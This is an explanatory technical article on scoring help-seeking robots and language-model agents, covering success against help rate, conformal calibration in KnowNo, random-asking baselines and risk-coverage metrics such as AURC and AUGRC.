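# How help-seeking agents are scored: task success against the number of help requests

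## Why is task success alone a poor score for an agent that can ask for help?

A help-seeking agent is a robot or a piece of software that carries out tasks for people and can stop partway through to ask a person for a missing fact, a decision or sometimes physical help. Robots that sort objects or explore tunnels can work this way, as can language-model agents that write code or use websites. The usual score for an agent is task success, the share of tasks that end as the person wanted. Asking for help usually raises that share, but it also takes somebody's attention, which task success doesn't measure.

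*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the KnowNo planning method, describes a kitchen robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave". Two bowls are on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The person means the plastic one, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

Suppose the robot asks before every action: which bowl, which shelf, how long to heat it. If the person always answers correctly, the robot completes every task it is physically able to do and gets a perfect score. But the person has had to stay in the kitchen and make every decision the robot was supposed to take over.

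A robot that never asks can also score fairly well. If it picks between the two bowls at random, it is right half the time. In the kitchen tests that included the bowl, a version of the robot that always acted on its highest-scoring option without asking completed 51% of tasks, compared with 76% for the version that asked. Some scoring rules raise a guesser's score further. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of office, coding and tool-use tasks with key details deleted, counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Under that rule, the robot that picks at random passes the bowl task with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, even though on average half its attempts put metal in the microwave.

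A success rate is even harder to interpret because a correct guess can come from sound inference as well as luck. When Pu and colleagues ran agents on 100 coding tasks with details missing, 35 proved benign, meaning agents reliably worked out the missing detail. Outcomes on another 34 varied between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79 out of 100 both with and without the ability to ask. That score combines sound inferences with lucky assumptions and doesn't show how many successes came from each.

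Studies disagree about whether the robot should ask about the bowl. One treats the question as prudent, but *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) puts the choice between a metal and a plastic bowl among instructions that look ambiguous but become clear once the planner considers safety. By that classification, a good robot takes the plastic bowl without asking.

### The basic terms

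A *help request* is any point where the agent stops to get information, a choice or an action from a helper. The *helper* is whoever or whatever answers, which in many tests is a program. *Unaided success* is the share of tasks the agent completes when it cannot ask for help, and *assisted success* is the share that the agent and helper complete together. The *help rate* is the share of steps, or of tasks, on which the agent asks for help. *Burden* is the demand that requests place on the helper, measured by their number or by the time, effort or interruption they involve.

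Measuring the benefit of asking requires running the agent twice on the same tasks, once with asking switched off. Looking only at the tasks where the agent did not ask would overstate how well it does without help, since those will mostly be the tasks it found easy. *Magentic-UI* (2025) tested Microsoft's web agent of the same name on 162 research questions. The agent completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with help from a language model that played the user and had background notes on each question.

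Two agents can succeed equally often with help but place very different burdens on the user. *Asking What Matters* (2026) compares CLARITI, a model trained to ask clarifying questions about software tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5. Both lead to success on about 36.8% of tasks, but CLARITI asks 3.0 questions on average and GPT-5 asks 5.1. On the tool-use tasks in *LHAW*, permission to ask raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the same 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

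Reporting the help rate beside the success rate and preferring the agent that asks less does not solve the problem either. Liang and colleagues point out that a low help rate is not good in itself, because a good planner should ask whenever the instructions are ambiguous. Agents that use computers tend to ask too little. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users give nine agents the same tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements. The agents asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had omitted. The average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the reworded ones. Asking too little does not explain all of that loss, since forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover it.

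### Counting requests

A help rate depends on its denominator, so two papers could report different rates for the same robot. Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food over 50 trials, each with several steps. With the KnowNo method, the arm asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a rival method, it asked on 72% of steps and in every trial. KnowNo's advantage is therefore 14 percentage points when counted by step and 8 when counted by trial.

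The gap between per-step and per-task request rates widens as tasks get longer. If an agent asks on a fraction *p* of steps, independently, the chance that a task of *n* steps contains at least one request is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that asks on one step in ten will therefore ask at least once in 88% of twenty-step tasks. On long tasks, per-task rates approach 100% and no longer distinguish one agent from another.

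Denominators can change within a single paper. Pu and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 asked something in 73% of trials on the tool-use tasks, with an average of 1.11 questions in each trial that contained any. Over 300 trials, that would make about 243 questions, but they report 186. The figures would agree if the 73% were the share of tasks on which the model asked in at least one of three trials.

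Another measure is the average number of options left after the robot's confidence filter, which was 1.72 per step in the food-sorting run. The robot asked only when more than one option remained, so an average below two must include steps where the person saw no question. The average is therefore a better measure of the planner's indecision than of how much the person had to read.

Counting questions avoids the problem of a denominator, but an agent can lower its count by putting several questions in one message. Pu and colleagues sorted the faults in their agents' questions and found that compound questions were the main source of the most common fault.

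The time a person spends helping is harder to disguise. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) plots success in a crafting game against this time, while varying how many times the agent may fail before it asks for help. With a higher limit, the person spends less time helping, but the agent's results become erratic because it either gets lucky or gets stuck in long loops of failure. On the harder task, human time levels off above zero as the limit rises. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), which simulates ten people supervising a hundred robots, divides the number of completed tasks by human time and calls the result return on human effort.

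The total time a person spends helping is also an incomplete measure, because ten one-minute interruptions are worse for most people than one ten-minute interruption. *LazyDAgger* (2021) proposes counting the switches between robot control and human control for this reason. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) instead uses separate penalties for notifying the person, for the answer, and for each period in which a task remains unfinished. If the agent withdraws a question before the person takes it up, only the notification penalty applies. Several agents share one person in the model, so one agent's question can delay another's, and separate counts for each agent don't capture that delay.

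All these measures rest on the assumption that fewer requests mean less burden. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against it. Twenty people supervised a walking robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking photographs of objects it had detected. Each did three ten-minute sessions and afterwards rated the workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which higher scores mean a heavier workload.

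| Alerts from the robot | Mean alerts per session | Mean workload | Mean area explored (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.5 | 569 |
| Fixed rule (robot stuck or slow) | 17.0 | 43.8 | 596 |
| Learned policy | 10.7 | 39.5 | 678 |

The session with no requests was the most tiring. Without alerts, people had to keep watching the robot themselves, and several said the alerts spared them this. The sample is small and mostly novices, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a count of zero requests still doesn't mean zero burden if people have to keep watching the robot.

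### What the helper actually does

Agents also ask for different kinds of help. Sometimes an agent asks for information, such as a file's location, a password, or what "the team" means in "send it to the team". Sometimes it asks the helper to make a choice, as when the robot holds up two bowls. In all other cases, the agent hands over part of the job and the helper does it.

In at least one widely used product, the agent seems to stop most often to offer a choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 completed turns of its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn is the work between a person's message and the agent's next stop. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to ask for diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval for an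 action in 11%. Claude sorted the stops itself, so the boundaries between these categories are imprecise.

Takeovers are more familiar from robotics. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) runs its experiments in a virtual office, where a lost delivery robot asks a passer-by to lead it to the right room. In *Fleet-DAgger*, supervisors steer a robot remotely or walk over and reset it by hand.

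Assisted task success counts the helper's work as well as the agent's. The Magentic-UI agent gained 21.6 points with help from a simulated user, and it asked for help in only 10% of tasks, about 1.1 times in each. The 10% does not include the user's comments on the agent's plan before work began, or the 18% of tasks in which the user supplied the final answer because the agent had not given one. How much of the gain belongs to the agent depends on how many of those final answers were right.

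### A worked example

We can compare scoring methods on equal terms using an invented example in which an agent attempts 100 tasks. Without help, it completes 60 and fails 40. Before acting, it gives each task a confidence score, and the 30 tasks with the lowest scores contain 24 of the 40 failures. The scores are informative but far from reliable, since the other 70 tasks contain 16 failures. The agent may ask for help at most once per task, so the number of requests equals the per-task help rate in per cent.

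If the agent never asks for help, it completes 60 of the 100 tasks. If it asks on every task, and the helper always replies immediately and correctly, it completes all 100, but 60 of its 100 requests are for tasks it would have completed anyway. Scored on success alone, always asking wins by 40 tasks, and it would still win if each answer took the helper longer than doing the task.

Choosing between these two policies, or any policy in between, requires deciding how many help requests one more completed task is worth. The answer will differ between a task where a mistake could start a fire in the microwave and one where it could leave a table badly formatted.

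The figure of 100 successes also depends on a perfect helper, who is never busy and never ignores a request. The 140 participants in the virtual office led the robot to the right room on only 29.3% of its requests and ignored 45.3% of them, and the busier they were, the less often they helped. The same agent asking the same questions can therefore score very differently with a different helper. Allowing more questions doesn't always help either. In customer-service tests with airline and retail tasks, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that success peaked at a moderate limit on questions and then levelled off or fell, apparently because redundant exchanges cluttered the agent's working context.

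## How is a curve of success against help rate drawn and read?

Most help-seeking agents can work anywhere between never asking and always asking, because they compute some measure of confidence and ask when it falls below a threshold. To draw the curve, a researcher runs the agent on the same tasks at several thresholds and plots assisted success against the help rate at each. The curve starts at the agent's unaided success and ends at whatever the helper can achieve when the agent asks about everything.

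For the invented agent with 100 tasks, the curve starts at 60 successes with no requests. At 30 requests it reaches 84, because a perfect helper turns the 24 failures among the agent's 30 least confident tasks into successes. The remaining 70 requests add only 16 more. Each of the first 30 requests therefore adds 0.8 successes on average, and each later one adds about 0.23. This bend in the curve at 30 requests is useful to anyone deciding how much help to offer.

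If each task involves a single decision, one run is enough to draw the whole curve. The researcher records the agent's confidence and whether its own answer was right, then works out what would have happened at every threshold. This doesn't work when tasks have several steps, because help at one step changes the situation the agent faces at the next. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) study robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. They point out that a stricter threshold doesn't guarantee a higher step help rate, since the robot may end up in easier situations. They therefore run complete tasks at every threshold they consider.

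Some agents have no threshold to vary, so each gives a single point on the plot. One example is Binary, a baseline that Ren and colleagues tested against their KnowNo method. It prompts the language model to label its own plan "Certain" or "Uncertain" and asks for help if the label is "Uncertain". A user who finds the requests too frequent can only ignore some of them at random, which moves the agent along a straight line towards its success rate without help.

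### What asking at random would achieve

With a competent helper, success rises with the help rate even if the agent asks at random. A rising curve therefore doesn't show that the agent asks at the right times, and random asking is the natural baseline.

Suppose the agent completes a share *u* of tasks unaided and asks on a randomly chosen share *h*. A perfect helper completes all the tasks in that share. The rest are an ordinary mix of easy and hard tasks, so the agent succeeds on a share *u* of them. The total is

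*h* + (1 − *h*)*u* = *u* + *h*(1 − *u*).

With *u* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.3, that is 0.72, or 72 successes. Asking on the 30 least confident tasks gave 84. Asking on 30 randomly chosen tasks would therefore have produced half of the agent's 24-task improvement, and the other 12 tasks come from using its confidence scores. An agent with perfect foresight would use all 30 requests on tasks it was about to fail and reach 90. The confidence scores therefore added 12 of the 18 successes that perfect foresight would add over random asking, or two thirds.

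The baseline drops when the helper makes mistakes. If the helper completes a share *a* of the tasks it receives, random asking gives *ah* + (1 − *h*)*u*. A helper who is right 80% of the time lowers the baseline in the example to 66. If the helper is right less often than the agent, random asking scores lower than never asking.

The straight line also stops applying when a task has several steps and the agent asks for help on individual steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step makes the task fail. Unaided success is 0.95¹⁰, again about 60%. If a perfect helper takes over a random 30% of steps, each step goes right with probability 0.965 and the task succeeds 70% of the time, slightly below the 72% on the straight line. Random help mostly goes to steps the agent would have gotten right anyway, and the one bad step usually goes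 uncorrected.

Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, with a separately trained robot policy as the helper. Their best-performing robot model completed 62.8% of tasks unaided. When it asked for help on 49% of steps, it completed 72.0% if a learned estimate of its own error chose the steps, and 65.5% if they were chosen at random. Choosing when to ask therefore accounts for 6.5 points of the 9.2-point gain. On one of the four groups of tasks, the model completed 70.8% with random asking and 72.0% with no help, but with 100 runs per task a gap that small could be chance.

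Random asking can be hard to beat. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to a simulated expert, across 19 environments that included mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. A rule that asks with a fixed probability, tuned beforehand, did better than the researchers expected and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. No method came first in more than three environments. The study scored each method over a range of penalties per query, so the result isn't strictly about help rates, but it is a good reason to distrust any curve drawn without a random baseline.

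### How KnowNo chooses when to ask

The 2023 KnowNo study set the pattern for reporting these curves in robot planning. It sets its threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a model's scores to choose a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one.

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible next actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and asks the model which letter is correct. The probability the model gives each letter is that option's score.
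2. The researchers collect 400 example scenarios and label the correct option in each. For every example they compute one minus the score of the correct option. The result is large when the model gave the right answer little probability.
3. They sort these 400 numbers and choose a cut-off, *q*. If ε is the failure rate they will accept and *N* the number of examples, *q* is the number in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, that is the 341st smallest.
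4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − *q*. These form the *prediction set*, the options it cannot rule out at the chosen confidence level.
5. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it shows the options to a person, who picks the right one, or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

In the microwave example, the cut-off for keeping an option was 0.21. Putting the plastic bowl in the microwave scored 0.44 and putting the metal one in scored 0.41, while two options involving the waste bins scored 0.08 and 0.03. The robot kept both bowl options, so it asked which bowl.

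The method works because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its number is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 possible ranks. The chance that it falls no higher than the 341st is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. When it does, the prediction set contains the right option. The robot takes that option if it is the only one left, and otherwise the person picks it out.

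That 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 examples the researchers might have drawn, and an unlucky set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate more strictly, so that 99% of possible calibration sets would reach the target rate. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, this means calibrating at roughly 89%.

For tasks with several steps, they score each example plan by its weakest step and calibrate on whole plans. The robot can then apply the resulting cut-off one step at a time, and the guarantee still covers the full plan. If several actions would be acceptable, they calibrate on the acceptable one with the highest score.

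The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration examples, the text describes the scene properly, the robot can carry out what it plans, and the helper is right.

Conformal calibration also places no limit on the number of help requests. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E, the share of correct plans in the kitchen tasks stayed at 87% but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. A calibrated planner makes up for a bad model by asking for help more often, so two calibrated planners will tend to have similar success rates but different help rates.

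The paper's result about minimal help concerns the average size of the prediction set, and it holds only if the model's scores are true probabilities. The same average size can lead to different numbers of requests. For example, three scenarios with one, one and four options left average two options and lead to one request, while three scenarios with two options each have the same average and lead to three requests.

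Newer robot policies often output continuous movements, so there is no list of options to score. Liu and colleagues instead calibrate on task outcomes. They run whole tasks at each candidate threshold, count the failures, and keep a threshold only if so few failures would be very unlikely at the maximum failure rate the user accepts. If that maximum is 10%, a policy failing at that rate would complete 50 runs without a failure only about 0.5% of the time. Because they test many thresholds, they require stronger evidence for each. They then choose the passing threshold with the lowest step help rate, which amounts to drawing the curve on separate calibration tasks and picking the point that needs the least help while still meeting the success target with high confidence. Across three robot models and four groups of tasks, the chosen point reached its success target in 11 of 12 cases.

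### What KnowNo's curves showed

Ren and colleagues drew their curves in a simulation where a robot arm moves coloured blocks and bowls around a table. Each instruction was vague because it used an odd name for an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), left the number open ("a few blocks"), or left the position open ("next to the green bowl"). The researchers ran 200 trials per method and varied the accepted failure rate from 25% down to 1%.

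The fairest comparison is with the Simple Set baseline, which uses the same scores but adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes the target. KnowNo had the better ratio of success to help along the whole curve. Its advantage grew as the instructions got vaguer, and at some success levels it needed up to 24% less help.

Another baseline, Ensemble Set, asked the model the same question with 20 different prompts and scored each answer by how often it appeared. It did well at low help rates and then stopped improving. In some scenarios none of the 20 prompts produced the right answer, so that option scored zero and the person never saw it, even when the help rate rose. A method whose curve flattens like this can match or beat another at low help rates and still have lower success at high ones.

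The average curve also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. With the accepted failure rate at 15%, KnowNo asked for help on 18% of tasks with oddly named objects, 69% of those with vague positions and 79% of those with vague numbers. If the benchmark had included a larger share of tasks with oddly named objects, the whole curve would have shifted left for the same robot.

The hardware tests compared single points. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods per trial according to a simulated person's preferences. In the other, a mobile robot carried out one-step kitchen tasks.

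| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request | Tasks with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (50 trials per asking method) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

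The plan success rates match because the researchers first found, in simulation, the setting at which Simple Set made as many planning errors as KnowNo, and then ran both on the real arm. This was the right choice, because if both methods had been given the same nominal failure rate of 25%, Simple Set would have asked on 87% of steps and KnowNo's advantage would have looked like 29 points instead of 14. Much of that gap would have come from Simple Set being more cautious at the same nominal setting.

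The study had no random-asking baseline, but the kitchen figures allow a rough estimate of one. The robot planned correctly 62% of the time without help. If it asked on a random 67% of tasks and the helper always gave the right answer, that rate would rise to 0.62 + 0.67 × 0.38, or 87.5%, compared with KnowNo's 87%. At Simple Set's help rate of 81%, random asking would give about 93%, compared with Simple Set's 87%.

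This comparison is a little unfair to KnowNo, whose helper could only choose from a shortened list of actions and had to stop the robot if the right one wasn't on it. Plan success counts a stop as a failure, though stopping is far better than putting metal in the microwave, and it doesn't account for a short list being quicker to read. Still, on plan success alone, the kitchen results give no sign that KnowNo chose when to ask any better than asking at random. For the sorting task, the same calculation gives random asking 71% plan success at KnowNo's step help rate, assuming the three steps are equally hard and independent. KnowNo reached 76%, but 50 trials are too few to establish a five-point difference.

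### Comparing two curves

One method dominates another if it achieves at least as much success at every help rate, and more at some. If the two methods make similar requests, there is then no reason to choose the second, however much someone wants to avoid requests. A single point can also dominate another if it has higher success and fewer requests. In the outdoor exploration study by Jiang and colleagues, the learned policy covered more ground than the fixed rule with fewer alerts. But the fixed rule depended on thresholds, such as sending an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. The researchers tuned these in advance and tested people at one setting, so a version of the rule that was slower to send alerts might have come closer to the learned policy.

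*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), which presents a training method for robot planners, provides a small but complete example of two curves. The paper notes that KnowNo-style planners apply conformal prediction to models that weren't trained with it in mind. It fine-tunes a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, with an extra penalty whenever the prediction set contains both the correct action and a wrong one. The penalty doesn't apply if the correct action is missing, so the model learns to include the correct action before it learns to exclude wrong ones. The paper compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning at four target success rates, using 400 missions in a grid world and three training runs. Before any fine-tuning, the model kept all six possible actions in its prediction set at every step, so it requested help every time.

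| Target | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: steps with a request | CoFineLLM: success | CoFineLLM: steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 96.1% | 3.7% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.2% | 97.6% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 12.7% | 98.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 98.8% | 14.4% | 99.0% | 13.3% |

CoFineLLM dominates on these averages, though the curves nearly meet at the strictest target. Both planners far exceed the looser targets, so a plot should show measured success rather than the target.

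Comparing along the rows also understates the difference here. At the 85% target, CoFineLLM's help rate is 2.7 percentage points lower and its success rate is higher. A straight line between the ordinary planner's first two points suggests that it would need to ask on about 6.3% of steps to reach 97.0% success, which CoFineLLM reaches by asking on 1.0%. Comparing at the same nominal setting, as the rows do, would have exaggerated the gap in KnowNo's sorting test.

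Curves that cross are harder to judge. Suppose a second invented agent also completes 60 of 100 tasks unaided. Its ten least confident tasks are all failures, but on the rest its confidence scores don't separate failures from successes. With ten requests it completes 70 tasks and the first agent about 68. With 30 requests it completes about 77 and the first agent 84. The lines cross at around 14 requests, so the second agent is the better choice for a helper who can answer ten questions, but not for one who can answer 30.

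Researchers sometimes reduce each curve to the area under it, which is the average success over all help rates. The first agent scores 86 and the second 83. Random asking scores 80 and perfect foresight 92, so every agent looks good if its area is reported without those two scores for comparison. The area also gives equal weight to every help rate, including those near 100%, where the person might as well do the job. By this measure the first agent ranks higher, even for a helper who has time for only ten questions. It is more useful to measure the area over only the help rates someone would accept, as long as the researcher fixes that range before seeing the curves.

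### How much of a difference is noise

Every point on the plot is uncertain in both directions, because success and the help rate are both estimated from a limited number of trials. With 200 trials, a success rate of 85% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. For the difference between two methods, the margin is about 7 points for success and nearly 10 for help rates around one half. When a gap is picked because it is the largest along a curve, like KnowNo's 24% reduction, its size is partly due to chance.

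The sorting test results are much less certain. With 50 trials for each method, the difference in plan success is zero plus or minus 17 points, so "equal plan success" is a weak claim. The task help rates of 92% and 100% mean that the methods asked for help in 46 and 50 trials. If the methods ask equally often, Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives a probability of about 0.12 for a gap at least this large.

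The step help rates are better evidence. Each trial has three items, so there are about 150 steps for each method. If the steps are independent, the 95% interval for the 14-point difference is roughly 3 to 25 points. Steps within a trial may well be related, which would widen the interval. So KnowNo probably did ask less often on the sorting task, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Recent results can be just as fragile. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, Sun, Li and Tian (2026) taught a robot policy called π0.5 to call on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it seemed about to fail. Success on LIBERO tasks rose from 191 of 200 runs to 195, a two-point gain with a 95% interval of about −1.6 to 5.6 points. The robot consulted Astra in 30.5% of runs. Consulting a perfect helper at random at that rate would be expected to produce 96.9% success, compared with the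 97.5% observed. When unaided success is already this high, good and bad timing look almost the same on the plot.

Precision improves slowly as trials are added. Reliably detecting a five-point difference when success is around 75% takes about 1,200 trials per method. Running both methods on the same tasks, or with the same people, takes fewer trials because it removes the variation between tasks or people from the comparison. Jiang and colleagues had each of their 20 participants work under all three alert conditions, so they could detect a difference in explored area smaller than the spread between participants.

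The area under a curve also needs a margin of error. Danesh and colleagues estimate one by bootstrapping. They resample their recorded runs at random 1,000 times and recompute the area each time.

### Which help rate goes on the horizontal axis

Unlike KnowNo's advantage in the sorting test, CoFineLLM's is larger by task than by step. At the 95% target, CoFineLLM lowers the step help rate by 3.0 percentage points, from 12.7% to 9.7%, and the share of missions with any request by 8.6 points, from 58.8% to 50.2%.

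Both patterns follow from the earlier formula for task help rates, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It predicts rates of 93% for KnowNo and 98% for Simple Set, close to the 92% and 100% observed. At step rates that high, nearly every task contains a request, so removing a few requests barely changes the task rate. When requests are rare, removing one often leaves a task with no requests. In a ten-step task with a step help rate of 11%, lowering the step rate by one percentage point lowers the task rate by about 3.5 points. The task rate is more useful to someone who can leave the room only if the robot never calls, while the step rate matters more to someone who has to stay anyway.

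An agent can also hand over many steps in one request. Sun and colleagues report that Astra took control in 6.5% of runs but carried out 12.4% of all steps. More than half of those steps came from four runs of one difficult task. In 48 of the 61 runs where the robot consulted Astra, Astra returned control without acting. All 139 runs without a consultation succeeded, so selective risk, the failure rate among tasks the agent handles without asking, was zero. But many consultations were unnecessary. When the researchers went back to the moment of the first call in these runs and let π0.5 continue alone, it succeeded 78% of the time.

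The threshold sweep in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* uses yet another horizontal axis. It is one of the few such sweeps with human helpers, in this case ten people with Minecraft experience. For crafting a stone pickaxe, human participation fell from nearly 30% to 10% when the agent was allowed three failures before a request instead of one. Success dropped sharply when the limit was raised beyond three. For the easier wooden sword, success stayed at 100% up to a limit of five.

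Participation here means the person's time divided by the total time the task took. A higher limit lowers this fraction both by reducing the person's work and by letting the agent spend longer failing alone. If a person helps for one minute in a ten-minute task and the agent then wastes another ten minutes, participation halves while the person's work stays the same. Part of the drop from 30% to 10% may come from the agent's extra time, so a plot of success against minutes of help would show the person's burden more reliably.

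The researchers also used this sweep to choose the limit of three for their main experiments, which included the same kinds of task as the sweep's two crafting tasks. A limit chosen this way usually looks somewhat better than it would on new tasks.

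## What does risk-coverage analysis measure, and when does it fit an agent?

Assisted success depends on both the agent and the helper, so a very good helper can make up for an agent that is bad at judging when to act alone. Risk-coverage analysis measures how often the agent fails on only the tasks it does without help. It comes from pattern recognition, where a classifier with a *reject option* can decline to label an input when the correct label is uncertain.

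Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described a recognition system by its error rate and its rejection rate, and derived the best rule for trading one against the other. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the rule as rejecting an input when the expected penalty for labelling it exceeds the penalty for rejecting it. If the penalty for a wrong label is ten times the penalty for a rejection, the system should reject an input whenever its chance of labelling it wrongly is above one in ten.

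Chow's rule requires a penalty for rejection and the true probability of an error. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied systems that learn from examples without knowing those probabilities. They described each system by its coverage, the share of inputs it labels, and by its error rate on those inputs. They also proved that a learner that must guarantee zero errors has to reject every input in some cases, even when a straight line separates the two classes perfectly.

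In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought the approach to deep learning. They argued that penalties are often hard to set, such as the penalty for an autopilot disengaging. Their method lets the user choose a maximum error rate instead. It sorts labelled examples by the network's confidence and searches for a confidence threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate stays below the maximum. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their network mislabelled about 6.5% of images when it had to label them all. With a maximum of 1%, it labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

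### Coverage and two kinds of risk

For an agent, *coverage* is the share of tasks it handles without asking, or one minus the task help rate. *Selective risk* is the failure rate among those tasks. *Generalised risk* is the share of all tasks that the agent handles without asking and fails.

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a researcher runs the agent on every task without help, records its confidence and the outcome, and sorts the tasks from highest to lowest confidence. For the first *k* of *N* tasks, coverage is *k*/*N*. Selective risk is the number of failures among those *k* tasks divided by *k*, and generalised risk is the same number divided by *N*.

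In the invented example, the agent's 70 most confident tasks contain 16 failures and the other 30 contain 24. If the failures are evenly spread within each group, the list gives these values:

| Tasks the agent keeps | Failures among them | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8 | 22.9% | 8% |
| 70 | 16 | 22.9% | 16% |
| 85 | 28 | 32.9% | 28% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |

Going from 35 tasks to 70 doubles the number of failures but leaves selective risk unchanged at 22.9%. Selective risk tells someone who receives a finished task how likely it is to be wrong. A person responsible for all 100 tasks needs the generalised risk, which is 16% at 70 tasks because 16 of the 100 will fail without anyone having had a chance to step in.

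Neither number includes the helper's work, but adding it gives assisted success. Let *c* be coverage, *r* selective risk, and *a* the share of handed-over tasks that the helper completes. The agent keeps a share *c* of the tasks and succeeds on 1 − *r* of them, while the helper receives the other 1 − *c*. So

assisted success = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*.

With a perfect helper, *a* is 1 and the formula becomes 1 − *cr*, which is one minus generalised risk. At 70% coverage this gives 84%, the same as the success rate at 30 requests on the curve of success against help rate.

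The value of *a* has to come from the tasks the agent hands over, which will usually be the harder ones. A person who completes 80% of all tasks might complete only half of the 30 handed over, and assisted success would then be 69% instead of 78%. Asking would still raise the success rate, since the agent completes only six of the 30 by itself. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether a company's agent is reliable enough to deploy, therefore models the result of human review as well as the agent's errors.

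"Coverage" has a second meaning in conformal prediction, the technique behind KnowNo, where it is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right answer. A planner can have 85% coverage in that sense and still ask for help on every task.

### The area under the curve and what is wrong with it

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, reduced the curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. It is the average selective risk over all *N* positions in the sorted list:

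AURC = (1/*N*) × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *N*, of (failures among the *k* most confident tasks)/*k*.

A lower AURC is better. The invented agent's AURC is about 0.26. An agent that chose tasks at random would have an expected selective risk of 40% at every coverage, and so an AURC of 0.40.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed that this average gives far too much weight to failures near the top of the list. A failure in position *k* adds 1/*k* to the selective risk there, 1/(*k* + 1) at the next position, and so on. With 100 tasks, a failure in first place adds 0.052 to the AURC, about seven times the 0.007 added by a failure in 50th place. The first position corresponds to an agent that asks for help on 99 of 100 tasks, which nobody would want to use.

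Their replacement is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. It divides the failures at every position by *N* instead of *k*:

AUGRC = (1/*N*) × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *N*, of (failures among the *k* most confident tasks)/*N*.

The same two failures now add 0.010 and 0.005. Three agents with ten tasks each are enough to see the difference:

| Positions of the failures (1 = most confident) | Unaided success | AURC | AUGRC |
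|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The agent in the bottom row fails more tasks than the one in the top row, and its confidence is worse at separating failures from successes. Its AURC is still lower, and therefore better, because the top-row agent happened to fail the task it was most confident about. AUGRC correctly ranks the top-row agent as better.

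If a help-seeking agent has a perfect helper, the generalised risk at each coverage is the share of tasks that still fail, so AUGRC is one minus the area under the curve of success against task help rate. The invented agent averages 86% success over all help rates, so its AUGRC is 0.14.

Traub and colleagues derive a formula that separates the agent's ability from its judgement. Let *s* be unaided success and let AUROC be the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so that 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. Then

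AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *s*(1 − *s*) + ½(1 − *s*)².

For the invented agent, *s* is 0.6 and AUROC is 0.75, so the two terms are 0.06 and 0.08. Perfect confidence scores would remove the 0.06 but not the 0.08, because an agent that fails 40 tasks without help still fails some of them whenever it asks for help with fewer than 40.

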